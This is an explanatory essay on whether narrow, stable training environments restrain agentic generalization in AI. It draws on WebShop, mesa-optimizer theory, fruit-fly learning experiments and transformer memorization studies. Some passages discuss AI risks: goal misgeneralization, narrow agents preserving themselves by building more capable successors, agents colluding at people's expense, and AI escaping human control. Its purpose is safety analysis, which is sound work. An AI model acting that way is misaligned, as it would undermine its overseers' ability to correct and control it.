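# Would limiting the diversity of training environments restrain agentic generalization in AI?

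## What would it mean to keep an AI's environment narrow?

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps, observing the result of each action before choosing the next. Safety researchers worry most about agents with flexible goal-directed control, which choose actions by their expected effect on a goal and change them when circumstances change. Such an agent might competently pursue the wrong goal in a setting where nobody had tested it. One proposed safeguard is to train and run each system only in narrow, stable environments. The hope is to prevent agentic generalization, in which the control a system learns carries over to environments outside its training.

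Two agents might both be able to buy sneakers online after training in very different environments. One has practised on a single shopping site, like the simulated store in *WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022), which has 1.18 million real products from Amazon and four types of page. An agent there can only type a search or click a button. The other agent has also practised shopping, but it has worked with thousands of tools, sites and games as well. Developers now build training collections of roughly that size. *Agent World Model* (2026) describes 1,000 synthetic environments for shopping, social media, finance, travel and other activities, and reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek has a pipeline that creates thousands.

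Both agents may buy the sneakers, but the shop-only agent could do it with habits that fit one site, where the search box is always on the opening page and the buy button always ends the session. These habits would work poorly for the widely trained agent, because the next site may have no search box. Advocates of narrow training hope that an agent that can succeed with such habits will learn nothing more.

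### How training shapes a system

A modern AI system is a neural network, a very large set of numbers called weights that turn an input into an output. Training adjusts the weights. For a language model, it usually begins with pretraining, in which the network repeatedly predicts how a text continues and has its weights adjusted to improve its predictions, using text about nearly everything. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that a model of human text has no goals of its own at this point. It can still behave as if it had goals. If a user writes a goal into the prompt and a surrounding program carries out the model's answers, the model will produce roughly what a person with that goal would have written next.

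Reinforcement learning works on attempts instead of texts. The agent tries something, a grader (often another program) scores the attempt, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. When the starting point is a pretrained language model, researchers call this reinforcement fine-tuning. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, set out the standard mathematics. Write θ for the weights and J(θ) for the average score that an agent with those weights achieves. Training then climbs in small steps:

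θ_new = θ_old + α ∇J(θ)

The term ∇J(θ) is the direction in which the average score rises fastest, and α sets the length of the step. The algorithm estimates that direction by comparing several attempts at the same task, and Xi and colleagues used eight. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the comparison yields no estimate. Developers therefore look for tasks that a model solves sometimes but not always, according to Barber and Denain, who interviewed people at AI laboratories and their suppliers for the research group Epoch AI in early 2026.

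This procedure reinforces an agent based only on its score. An agent that works out the consequences of each click gets the same reinforcement as one that follows a fixed routine if they buy the same shoes. Which kind of agent training produces depends on how easily the algorithm can find each one and how well each scores across all of the training. This is why the choice of environments could matter for safety.

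Training can also be narrow at one stage and broad at another. Systems that are narrow from start to finish are much rarer than those with a narrow last stage. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) includes a comparison with a model whose reinforcement learning was fairly narrow, using only search and code environments, but that model had already gone through broad pretraining like any other large language model. Even Yao and colleagues used pretrained language models in their shopping agents.

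### A thousand tasks or a thousand environments

Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, argue for more varied training, so they stand on the opposite side from the proposal. They supply the clearest definitions for discussing it all the same. An environment, in their scheme, is a set of rules that a computer can run, and they write it as six components:

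E = (S, A, T, O, Ω, Y)

| Symbol | Meaning | In the WebShop store |
|---|---|---|
| S | the states the world can be in | pages of four types: search, results, product, product details |
| A | the actions open to the agent | typing a query, clicking a button |
| T | how an action changes the state | each click leads to a fixed next page, and the same query always returns the same results |
| O | the observations the agent can receive | page text, together with the shopping instruction |
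| Ω | the rule that turns a state into an observation | a converter that strips each page down to simple text |
| Y | the signals that the environment sends back | a score between 0 and 1 after a purchase |

Zhang and colleagues write a task within an environment as x = (g, c, ρ₀, v), where g is the goal, c the constraints, ρ₀ the starting conditions and v the test of success. One WebShop instruction is to buy black-and-blue sneakers that suit rainy weather, have soft soles and cost less than 90 dollars. The goal is to buy the sneakers, the price limit is a constraint, the agent starts at the search page, and the test counts how many of four requirements the purchase meets (waterproof, soft sole, colour and price). If the agent buys the right kind of shoe for 80 dollars, and it is waterproof and the right colour but has a hard sole, the score is three quarters. A trajectory, written τ, records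 what the agent observed, what it did and what signal it received at each step of one attempt.

WebShop's 12,087 instructions cover many different products, but the store works the same way for all of them. Zhang and colleagues formalize this distinction with an "interaction kernel", which gives the probability of each next observation and signal, given everything the agent has seen and its current action. The kernel stays the same if the agent has to buy a sofa instead of sneakers, but it changes if the store requires a login, empties the basket after five minutes, or lets buyers cancel, and the agent's old habits may then fail.

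Developers can scale up the number of tasks within an environment or the number of environments. Adding tasks in one store raises an agent's average result in that store, measured after it has had some steps to adapt. Adding environments raises the average of such results across many sets of rules. An agent can do very well in the one store but badly on that wider average. Xi and colleagues observed something like this when they trained models in one environment at a time, using WebShop, a search-and-answer environment, a crafting game, a simulated household and a grid world. Training a 7-billion-parameter model only on the easier WebShop tasks raised its score on the harder ones from 17.4 to 77.5. The models improved much less in environments they had not trained in.

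A thousand copies of one store in a thousand colours are, for most purposes, one environment. Zhang and colleagues therefore measure the distance between two environments by how much their observable records could differ if an agent probed both in the most revealing way. If no probe can distinguish them, the distance is zero, however much the underlying code differs. Yao and colleagues found that agents trained in their simulated store did about as well on the real amazon.com and ebay.com. Although those sites have different products and search engines, a translator can convert their pages into the simple format the agents already know, with the same searching and clicking. This makes the real sites close to the training store, so the result is a weaker argument against limiting diversity than it might appear.

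The terms "task" and "environment" do not have settled meanings. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) defines a task as a bundle of a problem, an environment and a verification system, so a new task may include a new environment. Barber and Denain report that a single spreadsheet clone can hold hundreds of tasks, while coding environments often hold just one each. The number of "tasks" or "environments" a laboratory says it trained on is therefore weak evidence about diversity unless we know how they differ from one another.

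### Four kinds of narrowness

"Narrow" most plainly means few environments, but people also use the word for an environment that changes little over time, for a small set of goals, and for short horizons, meaning few steps between the start of an attempt and its outcome. A training setup can easily be narrow in some of these ways and not others. WebShop has a large set of goals but is narrow in the other three ways. It is a single environment, its catalogue and search engine never change, and its horizon is short. Xi and colleagues allowed ten turns there in training, compared with thirty in the simulated household.

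Even if a live online shop were the only site an agent ever saw, its prices, layout and stock would change from week to week. An agent relying on last month's routine would sometimes fail, and having to cope with such changes would give it some practice in adapting.

An environment can be narrow in some ways and not in others. Chess has fixed rules and a single goal, checkmate, but its games are long and branch enormously. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) cites chess, Go and shogi as games where the best programs of the time searched explicitly through possible moves. A proposal that only limits the number of environments would still allow training on chess. Horizon length also matters, and Bengio and colleagues list it separately. An AI that can plan only a short way ahead is less able to form complex and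 dangerous plans, whatever it knows.

### Restricting training and restricting use

After training, developers can also narrow what an agent is allowed to do, and many already do. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes tightly restricting an agent's operating scope, which makes the agent more controllable and less able to cause harm, but also far less general. Its examples include a customer-service portal that gives standard answers and a program that checks insurance-style claims. *The Perils of Agency* (2026) records how 35 developers handled the risks of their agent products. Eight limited which tools an agent could reach or how it could use them, and five scaled back the goals they gave it. One had replaced a fully adaptable agent with a predefined workflow.

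None of these measures removes anything the underlying model has learned. A broadly trained model behind a portal with three buttons keeps its other abilities, and they become usable again if someone widens its permissions or finds a way around the limits. Narrow training is meant to prevent such abilities from forming, but it doesn't stop someone from using the agent outside the environment it was trained for, such as by connecting a shop-only agent to a bank.

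The full proposal would impose both restrictions at once, which can be reasonable for some products. Although Zhang and colleagues favor variety, they largely agree that an agent in a fixed domain doesn't need to generalize across arbitrary worlds.

### The proposal in its original forms

Hubinger and colleagues stated the idea in a single paragraph headed "Task restriction". They were concerned about learned optimizers, for which they coined the term mesa-optimizers. A mesa-optimizer is a trained system that itself searches through possible actions or plans for ones that score well on an internal objective. They contrast this with a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle but does no searching; the person who designed it did. A neural network might be a bundle of well-tuned rules that training found, or it might do some searching of its own.

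They argue, partly with a toy formula, that diverse environments favour systems that search, because these can find good actions in situations that training never covered. They infer that highly restricting training tasks might make learned optimizers less likely. Developers could do this by building many separate AI services that together do what one general system would do, an idea associated with the researcher Eric Drexler. "Task" is used loosely here to cover both the whole range of training situations and the training objective, so restricting it means restricting both what Zhang and colleagues call environments and what they call tasks.

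Hubinger and colleagues claim only that restriction might lower a probability, and they offer theoretical considerations, not an experiment. They also weaken the claim a few lines earlier. Suppose the only training environment is one long, complicated maze. A general method for solving mazes is shorter than a list of every turn, so a training process that favours short solutions might settle on the general method.

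Bengio and colleagues divide agency into the range of actions open to a system, its drive toward goals, and its intelligence, which includes what it knows. They argue that an AI needs all three to pose the dangers of escaping human control. A narrow agent is one whose intelligence is restricted. Developers might train it on limited data for one job, or distil it from a general model by using that model's output to teach it. They can then confine its actions to that job, such as driving a car or running a drug-discovery robot, and have a separate AI without goals check its proposed actions. Bengio and colleagues think that if developers choose a domain that excludes skills like persuasion and hacking, the system could be superhuman at its work and still unable to escape human control by itself.

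Bengio and colleagues concede that narrowness does not eliminate the risks of agency, and say only that narrow systems "might be operated safely" if the remaining risk is small enough. A narrow agent that seeks to preserve itself might find a way to create a more capable successor. Several narrow agents with complementary skills might also collude. If two systems can reach their goals more easily by cooperating at people's expense, it is rational for both to cooperate, even if nobody programmed them to. For these reasons, Bengio and colleagues regard a strictly non-agentic AI as the safest kind.

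Collusion is a particular concern for the plan to replace one general system with many services, because the services are designed to have complementary skills that together cover everything the general system can do. But collusion also requires systems that pursue goals and can see the advantage in working together. Hubinger and colleagues hoped that restricted training would make such systems less likely. Bengio and colleagues instead allow that the narrow system is an agent and rely on its ignorance, so evidence could easily support one version of the proposal and undermine the other.

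### Planning, reach and goals

Testing either version means keeping three questions apart: whether a system plans, how far its competence reaches, and which goal it pursues.

We often cannot tell from behaviour alone whether a system plans. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by its internal workings, and Bengio and colleagues note that one chess program may search through a tree of moves while another, a trained network, proposes its move at once. Both may play well. The tree-searching program also shows that a system can plan within a single narrow domain, since it looks many moves ahead but can only play chess.

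It is easier to measure how far an agent's abilities extend beyond its training environments. Researchers test the agent in an environment that they kept out of training and record how well it does. A high score shows that something carried over, which might be planning, knowledge from pretraining, or a habit that happens to fit the new rules too.

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when its planning and reach are both as intended. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red, then moved to mazes with blue doors and red objects that are not doors. The agent might blunder about, which would mean its competence did not carry over. It might go to a blue door, as its designers wanted. Or it might go efficiently to the red objects, because "reach something red" earned the same reward in training as "reach a door". Going to the red objects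 would be goal misgeneralization, the competent pursuit of a goal other than the one training was meant to teach. A narrow training set makes this hard to rule out in advance, because when every door is red, the designers cannot tell from the agent's scores which of the two goals it learned.

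## Why do stable environments favour fixed behaviour in living things?

The hope that narrow training will restrain generalization in AI has an older counterpart in biology. An animal whose surroundings never change can live by fixed habits and would gain nothing from being able to do anything else. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith gave this idea its best-known form, the environmental complexity thesis, in his 1996 book *Complexity and the Function of Mind in Nature*. Seth quotes the thesis as a single sentence in *Agent-Based Modelling and the Environmental Complexity Thesis*: "The function of cognition is to enable the agent to deal with environmental complexity."

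Godfrey-Smith uses "cognition" to mean a group of capacities that includes perception, memory, internal representation of the world and decision making. He calls an environment complex if it has many different states and simple if it is the same throughout. A thing's function is the effect that explains why it exists, usually because natural selection kept it for that effect. The thesis is therefore a historical claim that animals have minds because ancestors that could respond to a varied world left more descendants than those that could not.

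Godfrey-Smith presents a complex environment as necessary for cognition, but does not claim that it always produces cognition. The proposal to restrict training depends on the claim of necessity. If flexible control develops only where there is variety to deal with, removing the variety should remove the reason for flexible control to develop.

Flexibility also benefits an organism only when the things that vary matter to it and are reliably accompanied by something it can perceive. In *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition*, Turner, Morgan and Griffiths (2024) give the example of a jelly that hunts plankton by moving toward the light they emit. The plankton change location, and the light is a good sign of where they are. If plankton were equally dense everywhere, the jelly could drift instead. If many other things glowed in the same way, following the light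 would help it little.

### A model with two states

Godfrey-Smith's chapter *Adaptive plasticity* treats the problem as a choice under uncertainty. The environment can be in several states, the right response to one state is wrong for another, and the organism has imperfect information about which state the environment is in.

The simplest version has two states. The common one occurs with probability p, which is at least one half, and the rare one occurs the rest of the time. Behaviour that matches the state pays 1 and behaviour that doesn't pays 0. A fixed organism always acts as if the common state held, so it earns p on average. A flexible organism follows a cue that is right with probability r, and it pays a cost c for being able to do so. It earns r − c, whichever state is common. Flexibility therefore wins when

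r − c > p

Suppose the cue is right 90% of the time and flexibility lowers the payoff by 0.1, where a full payoff is 1. A flexible organism then averages 0.8, so it does better than a fixed one only if p, the share of time the common state holds, is below 0.8. If the common state holds 60% of the time, the fixed organism averages 0.6 and does worse, but at 95% it averages 0.95 and easily does better.

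| Cue reliability r | Cost c | Flexible behaviour earns | Flexibility wins when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | p is below 0.8 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | p is below 0.6 |
| 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.45 | never |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | p is below 0.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | p is below 1 |

When a cue is right only 55% of the time, the benefits of flexibility don't outweigh its drawbacks, even if the two states of the environment are equally common. Fixed behaviour can therefore be favoured by a stable environment or by a variable one whose changes the organism cannot reliably detect.

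With r at 0.9 and no cost, flexible behaviour still does worse than fixed behaviour when p is above 0.9, but only because the organism always follows its cue. If it also knew how common each state was, it would ignore a cue for the rare state whenever p exceeded r, and would then earn p, the same as an organism with fixed behaviour. An organism that weighs its cues this way earns the larger of p and r, minus c, so it can do worse than a fixed one only if c is above zero.

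The two mistakes in this model are equally bad, which is rarely true in nature. Turner and colleagues work out a version in which they differ, using a jellyfish that can flee or stay calm. Its rival ignores all information and swims briskly all the time, which protects it from predators but burns energy. The jellyfish that uses cues does better when

(1 − q)(1 − f)S − q m L > k y

Here q is the probability that a predator is present, f is how often the jellyfish flees when there is no predator, and m is how often it overlooks one. S is what it gains by staying calm when it is safe, and L is what it loses by failing to flee when a predator is present. The jellyfish also loses k for each unit of the sensor's quality, y. The first term is the energy saved by not fleeing all the time, and the second is the harm from overlooked predators. The sensor is worth having only if the first term minus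 the second is greater than ky.

Turner and colleagues define complexity as the ratio of the two stakes, (1 − q)S divided by qL. It is near 1 when both mistakes matter about equally and near 0 when only one matters. A changing world can still be fairly regular by this definition, because the animal can safely treat most of the changes alike. Turner and colleagues find that cognition can still be useful in a moderately regular world. An animal with a poor sensor can benefit from the sensor by fleeing at the faintest hint of danger, because it then seldom makes the fatal mistake.

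When a complex environment becomes more regular, animals can lose their flexibility or refine it, depending on what they can already do. In one example, a predator is present a quarter of the time. Escaping it is worth 70, overlooking it is worth 35, staying calm in safety is worth 10, and fleeing needlessly is worth nothing. The complexity ratio is 0.86. If predators become deadlier, so that overlooking one is worth 0, the ratio falls to 0.43 and the environment is more regular. A population whose senses are still crude is then replaced by animals that always flee. A population that already detects predators well keeps its senses and evolves better ones, because mistakes now do more harm. A language model already has a great deal of flexibility before narrow fine-tuning, so it looks more like the second population.

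### Breeding flies that learn

Fruit flies can produce a new generation in two weeks, so biologists can change their environment and watch whether learning evolves. Dunlap and Stephens tested the theory most directly in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference* (2009). Over 30 generations, they controlled how reliably a fly's experience indicated the best action, which corresponds to r, and how fixed the best action was, which corresponds to p.

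Theory predicts that animals will evolve to learn where experience is reliable and the best action keeps changing, and will evolve unlearned preferences where the best action stays the same. Dunlap-Lehtilä's (2009) dissertation, *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory*, which also reports this work, found that whether learning evolved depended on both features together, not on either alone. A second experiment varied the reliability of smells and colours separately. After 40 generations, flies from environments with reliable smells were better at learning about smells, and flies from environments with reliable colours were better at learning about colours.

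These results support the p and r of the model. The evidence for c comes mainly from experiments by Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki, which Kawecki reviews in *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning*. They offered flies two places to lay eggs, one made with orange juice and one with pineapple juice. For the first three hours, one also contained quinine, which flies find bitter. The researchers later gave the flies fresh batches without quinine, and bred the next generation only from eggs laid on the flavour that had not been bitter. The bitter flavour alternated between generations, so an inborn preference for either flavour would have been useless half the time.

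The original flies showed no detectable learning in this test, but within two dozen generations all the selected populations showed learning. Unselected flies could reach similar scores with enough practice, but they learned more slowly and had forgotten most of what they had learned after an hour, while the selected flies still remembered it after three.

The better learners competed less well as larvae. Mery and Kawecki put eggs from each population into vials with a white-eyed competitor strain and too little food for all of them. Unselected flies made up about 80% of the survivors in their vials, and better learners about 55% in theirs. The better learners also aged faster. Females had lifespans 15% shorter than unselected females, and males 10% shorter than unselected males, although few wild flies live long enough for this to matter much.

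The trade-off also appears in reverse. Flies that researchers bred to survive on poor food, or to age slowly, were worse learners, so the trade-off is unlikely to be an accident of one set of laboratory populations. However, learning ability did not trade off against resistance to parasitic wasps.

Those are drawbacks of having the ability, whether or not a fly uses it. In *An operating cost of learning in Drosophila melanogaster* (2004), Mery and Kawecki looked for a drawback of using it. They trained flies from five populations of good learners and five unselected populations for twelve two-day cycles. In each cycle, the flies learned from the taste of quinine to avoid pineapple on one day and orange on the next. From about the twelfth day, the good learners laid fewer eggs than untrained flies from the same populations, and the gap grew. The unselected flies tasted just as much quinine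 but had no such decline, so the taste itself did not cause it. The cause could be the energy spent on learning, or confusion from many contradictory memories.

Kawecki reports another result, which weakens the hope that a narrow environment produces only narrow abilities. The selected flies were also better at learning to avoid an odour that came with violent shaking, even though this test involved different smells, a different punishment and a different behaviour. Their ancestors had faced only one kind of problem, with two flavours, but selection on that problem had improved a fairly general ability to learn from bad experiences.

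### When the right choice never changes

Alternating the correct fruit between orange and pineapple made learning useful to the flies. In *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference in Drosophila*, Mery and Kawecki (2004) tested what would happen without that alternation. For 47 generations, orange was always correct for some populations and pineapple for others. Half the populations of each kind got the quinine lesson before choosing, and the rest had to rely on inborn preference.

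Learning ability improved in the populations that got the lesson, even though their environment always favoured the same choice. Mery and Kawecki had predicted this from an earlier model, in which learning remains useful as long as the inborn response falls short of the best one. According to Kawecki, the flies started with an inborn preference of about 57% for orange and 40% for pineapple, so flies relying on instinct alone would have laid many eggs in the wrong place.

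The chance to learn also slowed the evolution of an inborn preference for orange and sped up the evolution of one for pineapple. Kawecki suggests that flies already leaning toward the right flavour all did well after a lesson, so their inherited differences mattered less. Among flies leaning the wrong way, the lesson would have mostly helped those with the weakest bias, making inherited differences matter more.

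Stable environments thus favour fixed behaviour in the long run, once habits have had time to become good. Before then, even a constant environment can favour learning. A neural network's training might also stop before that point, while the network still relies on something more flexible than habit.

Fixed and flexible behaviour can also coexist in one animal. Raine (2009), in *Cognitive Ecology*, describes butterflies that find their common green host plants by inborn bias but can learn to seek out rare red ones. This limits the drawbacks of staying flexible. Someone who watched these butterflies only among green plants might wrongly conclude that they were capable only of fixed behaviour. Developers could make the same mistake about an AI agent they observe only in its training environment.

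### Bacteria and simulated foragers

Evidence for Godfrey-Smith's thesis also comes from organisms without nervous systems. Bacteria sense their surroundings with signalling proteins, and microbiologists treat the number of these proteins encoded in a genome as a sign of how complex the organism's environment is. Lyon (2017), in *Environmental complexity, adaptability and bacterial cognition*, uses certain signalling systems as a proxy for cognitive complexity and argues that they support the thesis, but warns that the number of proteins alone is not always a reliable guide to how complex a bacterium's behaviour is. This evidence is a correlation across species, so it is weaker than the evidence from the fly experiments, where researchers set the environment.

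Simulations allow the same control as the fly cages, and they can also vary the penalty for having a brain. Seth connects them to the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety: an agent needs varied responses to keep varied surroundings from affecting what it must hold steady. For example, a thermostat has to switch a refrigerator on and off because the kitchen warms and cools. Seth describes a simulation by Fletcher, Zwick and Bedau in which agents evolved on a grid with food spread evenly, randomly or in waves. As the agents evolved, the variety of their responses approached the amount of information in their environment, as Ashby's law would suggest.

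*Energy Costs and Neural Complexity Evolution in Changing Environments* (Heesom-Green, Shock and Nitschke, 2025) reports a more recent simulation, which used trained neural networks and got a result that the simple form of the thesis does not predict. The simulation placed agents on a 20-by-20 grid with ten edible and ten poisonous items that differed in colour. Each episode lasted 100 steps and had one to four seasons, each with new food colours. The shape of the networks evolved over 400 generations in populations of 150, and every agent also learned by reinforcement during its lifetime. The team ran each version 20 times.

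When larger networks needed no extra energy, the number of seasons did not significantly affect the size or structure of the networks that evolved. Networks grew in both static and changing worlds. Heesom-Green and colleagues then made each step use more energy in proportion to the network's size, and more seasons led to smaller networks. They attribute this to agents in seasonal worlds finding less food and so being unable to support as large a network. They point to similar findings in nature, where strong seasons often go with smaller brains in frogs and marsupials, and where large-brained birds evolved about as often in stable environments as in changing ones.

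This is good evidence that environmental change does not by itself make networks bigger, and that the effect of change depends on how heavily size is penalised. It is poor evidence about flexibility. The seasons always came in the same order, and as Heesom-Green and colleagues describe them, no colour was edible in one season and poisonous in another. An agent could do well all year with one fixed list of four colours to eat and four to avoid. Extra seasons made the list longer but, unlike the flies' alternating flavours, never required an agent to respond differently to the same colour. The networks also had no memory to track the season.

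### Complex behaviour from simple mechanisms

All of this evidence concerns what organisms do or rough indications of what is inside them, and both are easy to over-interpret. Seth repeats Herbert Simon's famous example of an ant crossing a beach. The ant follows one simple rule for avoiding obstacles, and its path is intricate because the beach has many small clumps of sand to avoid. An observer who can't see the clumps might suppose that something elaborate is steering the ant.

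Seth uses the ant to criticize Godfrey-Smith for using "cognition" to mean both behaviour and the mechanism that produces it. Natural selection acts on an animal's inner workings only through their effect on what it does, so a varied world can require varied behaviour without requiring a complex mechanism to produce it. The same is true of reinforcement learning, which also rewards only results.

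Researchers often take flexible behaviour as the best sign that an animal can plan or reason about other minds. In *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?*, Mikhalevich, Powell and Logan note that nobody had systematically defended this inference and that simpler mechanisms can frequently explain the behaviour. They would still keep the inference. They argue that scientists should not automatically prefer the simpler explanation, and that evidence from evolution can help them decide. If unrelated lineages in similar environments have evolved the same cognitive trait, that is some reason to expect it in another lineage in that kind of environment.

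That repair is hard to apply to AI because it relies on a record of many lineages and on independent evidence about how some of their members think. It also assumes much of what supporters of narrow training need to establish, namely that certain kinds of environment are reliably associated with certain mechanisms.

The biological evidence is mostly about abilities much simpler than planning. A fly that avoids pineapple after a bitter taste has learned from experience, but the experiment does not show that it compares the expected results of different actions, as flexible goal-directed control requires. The flies show that in some environments, using cues and learning from them can be enough of a burden that selection does not favour them. Planning seems to need more machinery, so it is reasonable to suspect that it would be at least as great a burden on an animal, though none of these experiments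 measured that.

### What would flexibility cost a network?

To apply the two-state model to an AI agent, we must identify what is stable in its training. WebShop's layout never changes, so p is 1 for layout, and the model predicts fixed behaviour. But the instructions do change, and an agent that ignored them would buy the same product every time, so training must make it respond to them. A single environment can therefore contain plenty of what Godfrey-Smith calls complexity.

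Even when training is stable, it favours fixed behaviour only if flexibility has a disadvantage. Without one, an agent that can weigh its cues does as well as one that acts from habit. A network doesn't need food, so the disadvantage has to be something else that affects the outcome of training.

Training steps are the most promising candidate. A routine that fits one store may take fewer updates to find than a method for working out what each click will do. Once the routine succeeds on every attempt, a model trained like that of Xi and colleagues would have nothing left to learn from, so the routine has an advantage if training finds it first. But this advantage depends on where training starts. The flies in Mery and Kawecki's experiments began as poor learners, whereas a pretrained language model may already have a general method that works well enough in the store, so training wouldn't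 need to find one.

Limited capacity might also favour fixed behaviour, because weights that support flexible control are not available for anything else. This could matter a great deal in a small network, but a very large one may have spare capacity, and the usual training objective, the average score J(θ), does not penalise size. That omission may matter, because the simulated foragers developed similar networks in static and changing worlds when size was not penalised. General methods can also take less capacity to store than habits, as in the long maze that Hubinger and colleagues imagined.

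Only some kinds of flexibility add running time. A standard network does roughly the same amount of arithmetic each time it processes an input of a given length, so planning within that calculation takes no extra time. Planning in writing does take longer, and so does trying out a few actions to see what they do. Trying out actions is also risky when the number of turns is limited, because a shopping agent, for example, may run out of turns before it buys anything.

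Developers could also penalize long reasoning or network size. Heesom-Green and colleagues found that penalizing size produced smaller networks that gathered about as much food. However, such a penalty applies to everything that takes up space, so it could affect a bulky collection of habits more than a compact planner. The fly experiments didn't require a penalty aimed at learning, because better learning turned out to carry its own disadvantage.

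The analogy with evolution is weakest for abilities that an agent already has. Animals that live in dark caves often lose their sight over many generations, and selection favours this loss because eyes use energy. Turner and colleagues note that a blowfly's retina alone uses 8% of its energy. Narrow training on shopping might accidentally damage an unused ability, such as planning a bank transfer, by changing weights that both skills share. But it doesn't select against the unused ability in the same way, because keeping that ability doesn't lower the agent's score in the store.

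## Does theory predict that varied training produces planners?

Stable surroundings favour fixed behaviour in animals when flexibility has drawbacks. Hubinger and colleagues make a similar argument about neural networks, where the drawback is the training effort that flexibility requires. Developers can do only a limited amount of training, and they can divide it between good habits and an ability to search for a good action when the time comes. Habits need separate practice for each kind of situation, but one search ability can serve them all, so training a model to search becomes more worthwhile as its training becomes more varied.

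Hubinger and colleagues measure both kinds of effort in bits. One bit of optimization halves a set of candidates, so ten bits are enough to pick one option out of 1,024. Training supplies bits by narrowing down the possible policies (a policy is the rule an agent follows in turning what it observes into actions). A system that searches supplies further bits while it runs, by narrowing down its possible actions. The best amount of search is the value of x that maximizes

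(P − f(x)) / N + x

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N | the number of different situations in training, each of which needs its own policy |
| P | the total bits that training supplies, roughly proportional to the number of training steps |
| x | the bits of search that the trained system does for itself in each situation |
| f(x) | the bits of training it takes to produce a system capable of x bits of search |

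The fraction is how much habits contribute in each situation. Building the search ability uses up f(x) bits, and the N situations share the rest. The final x is not divided by N because the system can apply its full search ability to whichever situation it is in.

Suppose, for example, that building x bits of search uses f(x) = x² of a training budget P of 10,000, so each extra bit is harder to build than the last. The slope of the total is then 1 − 2x/N, which reaches zero at x = N/2. The best amount of search is therefore half the number of situations, up to a limit of 100 bits, which uses the whole budget.

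| Situations (N) | Best search (x*) | Bits from habits | Total bits per situation | Total with no search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 997.5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 |

With ten situations, search adds only 2.5 bits to the 1,000 that habits alone would supply, a gain that real training might easily miss. With 200 situations, search doubles the total. If longer training raises P to 40,000, the best amount of search for ten situations stays at 5 bits and all the extra effort goes into habits, while the best amount for 1,000 situations doubles to 200 bits.

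The table gives less support for modest restrictions. Cutting the number of situations from 1,000 to 200 leaves the amount of search unchanged, because the training budget was already the limiting factor.

A different f gives a threshold instead of a gradual rise. If every bit of search takes 100 bits of training, so that f(x) = 100x, the total is P/N + x(1 − 100/N). Below 100 situations, each bit of search takes away more through lost habits than it adds, so the best amount is zero. Above 100, the whole budget should go into search. A fixed initial requirement also produces a threshold. If search takes 2,500 bits before the x² begins to count, the best amount is zero up to 100 situations and then jumps to about 50 bits. Such a requirement is plausible because, as Hubinger and colleagues point out, much of a search algorithm may have to be in place before it improves performance. Without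 knowing f for a real network, a developer can't tell whether 50 environments are few enough to be safe or already too many.

### The assumptions behind the formula

Some of this toy model's simplifications matter a great deal. N is the number of situations that need completely different policies, not the number of environments, and Hubinger and colleagues admit that the count depends on how finely one divides them. For WebShop, N is close to 1 if the same searching and clicking works for every instruction, and in the thousands if each purchase needs its own approach. Removing environments lowers N only if the remaining situations can share policies.

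Most real situations overlap to some extent. If every habit helped equally in all N situations, the training effort would not have to be divided among them. The total would be P − f(x) + x, and with f(x) = x², the best x would be half a bit regardless of how varied the training was.

The model also assumes that a search ability takes the same effort to build however varied the training is. Hubinger and colleagues reason that optimization is a general procedure that looks much the same everywhere, though they accept that the effort won't be completely independent of N. This seems doubtful for agents. To search usefully, an agent has to know which actions are available, what each would lead to and how good the result would be, all of which differ between a spreadsheet and a shop. If the effort rose in proportion to N, so that f(x) = Nx², the best amount of search would again be half a bit at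 any level of diversity, and more varied training would no longer favor planning. The effort probably does rise with N, but less than proportionally, since an agent can discover some of what it needs by looking around.

Two further assumptions concern running time, which limits x, and training, which may never reach the best x given by the formula. Training makes small changes to the weights, and these mostly have to improve the score, so it can miss an excellent planner if all the half-built planners near it perform badly. Hubinger and colleagues expect planners to be easier to reach in larger networks and in networks that can store intermediate results.

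Having to predict people may also push a system toward planning, even when its training environments vary little. People pursue goals, so predicting them may require some machinery for representing how goals lead to actions, and the system could reuse that machinery to choose its own actions. A customer-service agent that works on only one website still deals with people, so this could apply to it too.

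### Memorizing and generalizing in small networks

The quantities in the formula are hard to measure in a real agent, but researchers have tested a related trade-off in small transformers, the type of network behind language models. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) used three set-ups. In the simplest, each training sequence listed the types of ball drawn from one of D urns, and the network had to predict the next ball. A network can do this by memorizing the contents of every urn and inferring which one the sequence came from. It can also count how many balls of each type have appeared so far, which works even on urns that weren't in the training data. The networks ended up memorizing when trained on few urns and counting when trained on many.

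With an intermediate number of training urns, the networks counted at first, then switched to memorizing as training continued. Wurgaft and colleagues explain this by a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. Memorizing gives better predictions for the training urns, but it becomes more complex with every added urn, and networks have a bias toward simple solutions that only a lot of data can overcome. A formula based on this idea with three adjustable parameters predicted the networks' outputs almost perfectly without using their weights.

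In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) looked inside networks trained on a similar problem. The training sequences came from different Markov chains, rules that give the probability of each next state from the current one, and the paper found evidence of two thresholds in the number of chains. Below the first, the networks memorized the chains. Between the two, they learned a method that worked on any chain but lost it with enough further training. Above the second, they kept the general method indefinitely. Gibson and colleagues attribute the first threshold to which of two circuits forms faster, and the second to the network's limited capacity for storing chains. A network with more capacity should therefore be able to memorize more chains, so the same training collection could be narrow for a large model and varied for a small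 one.

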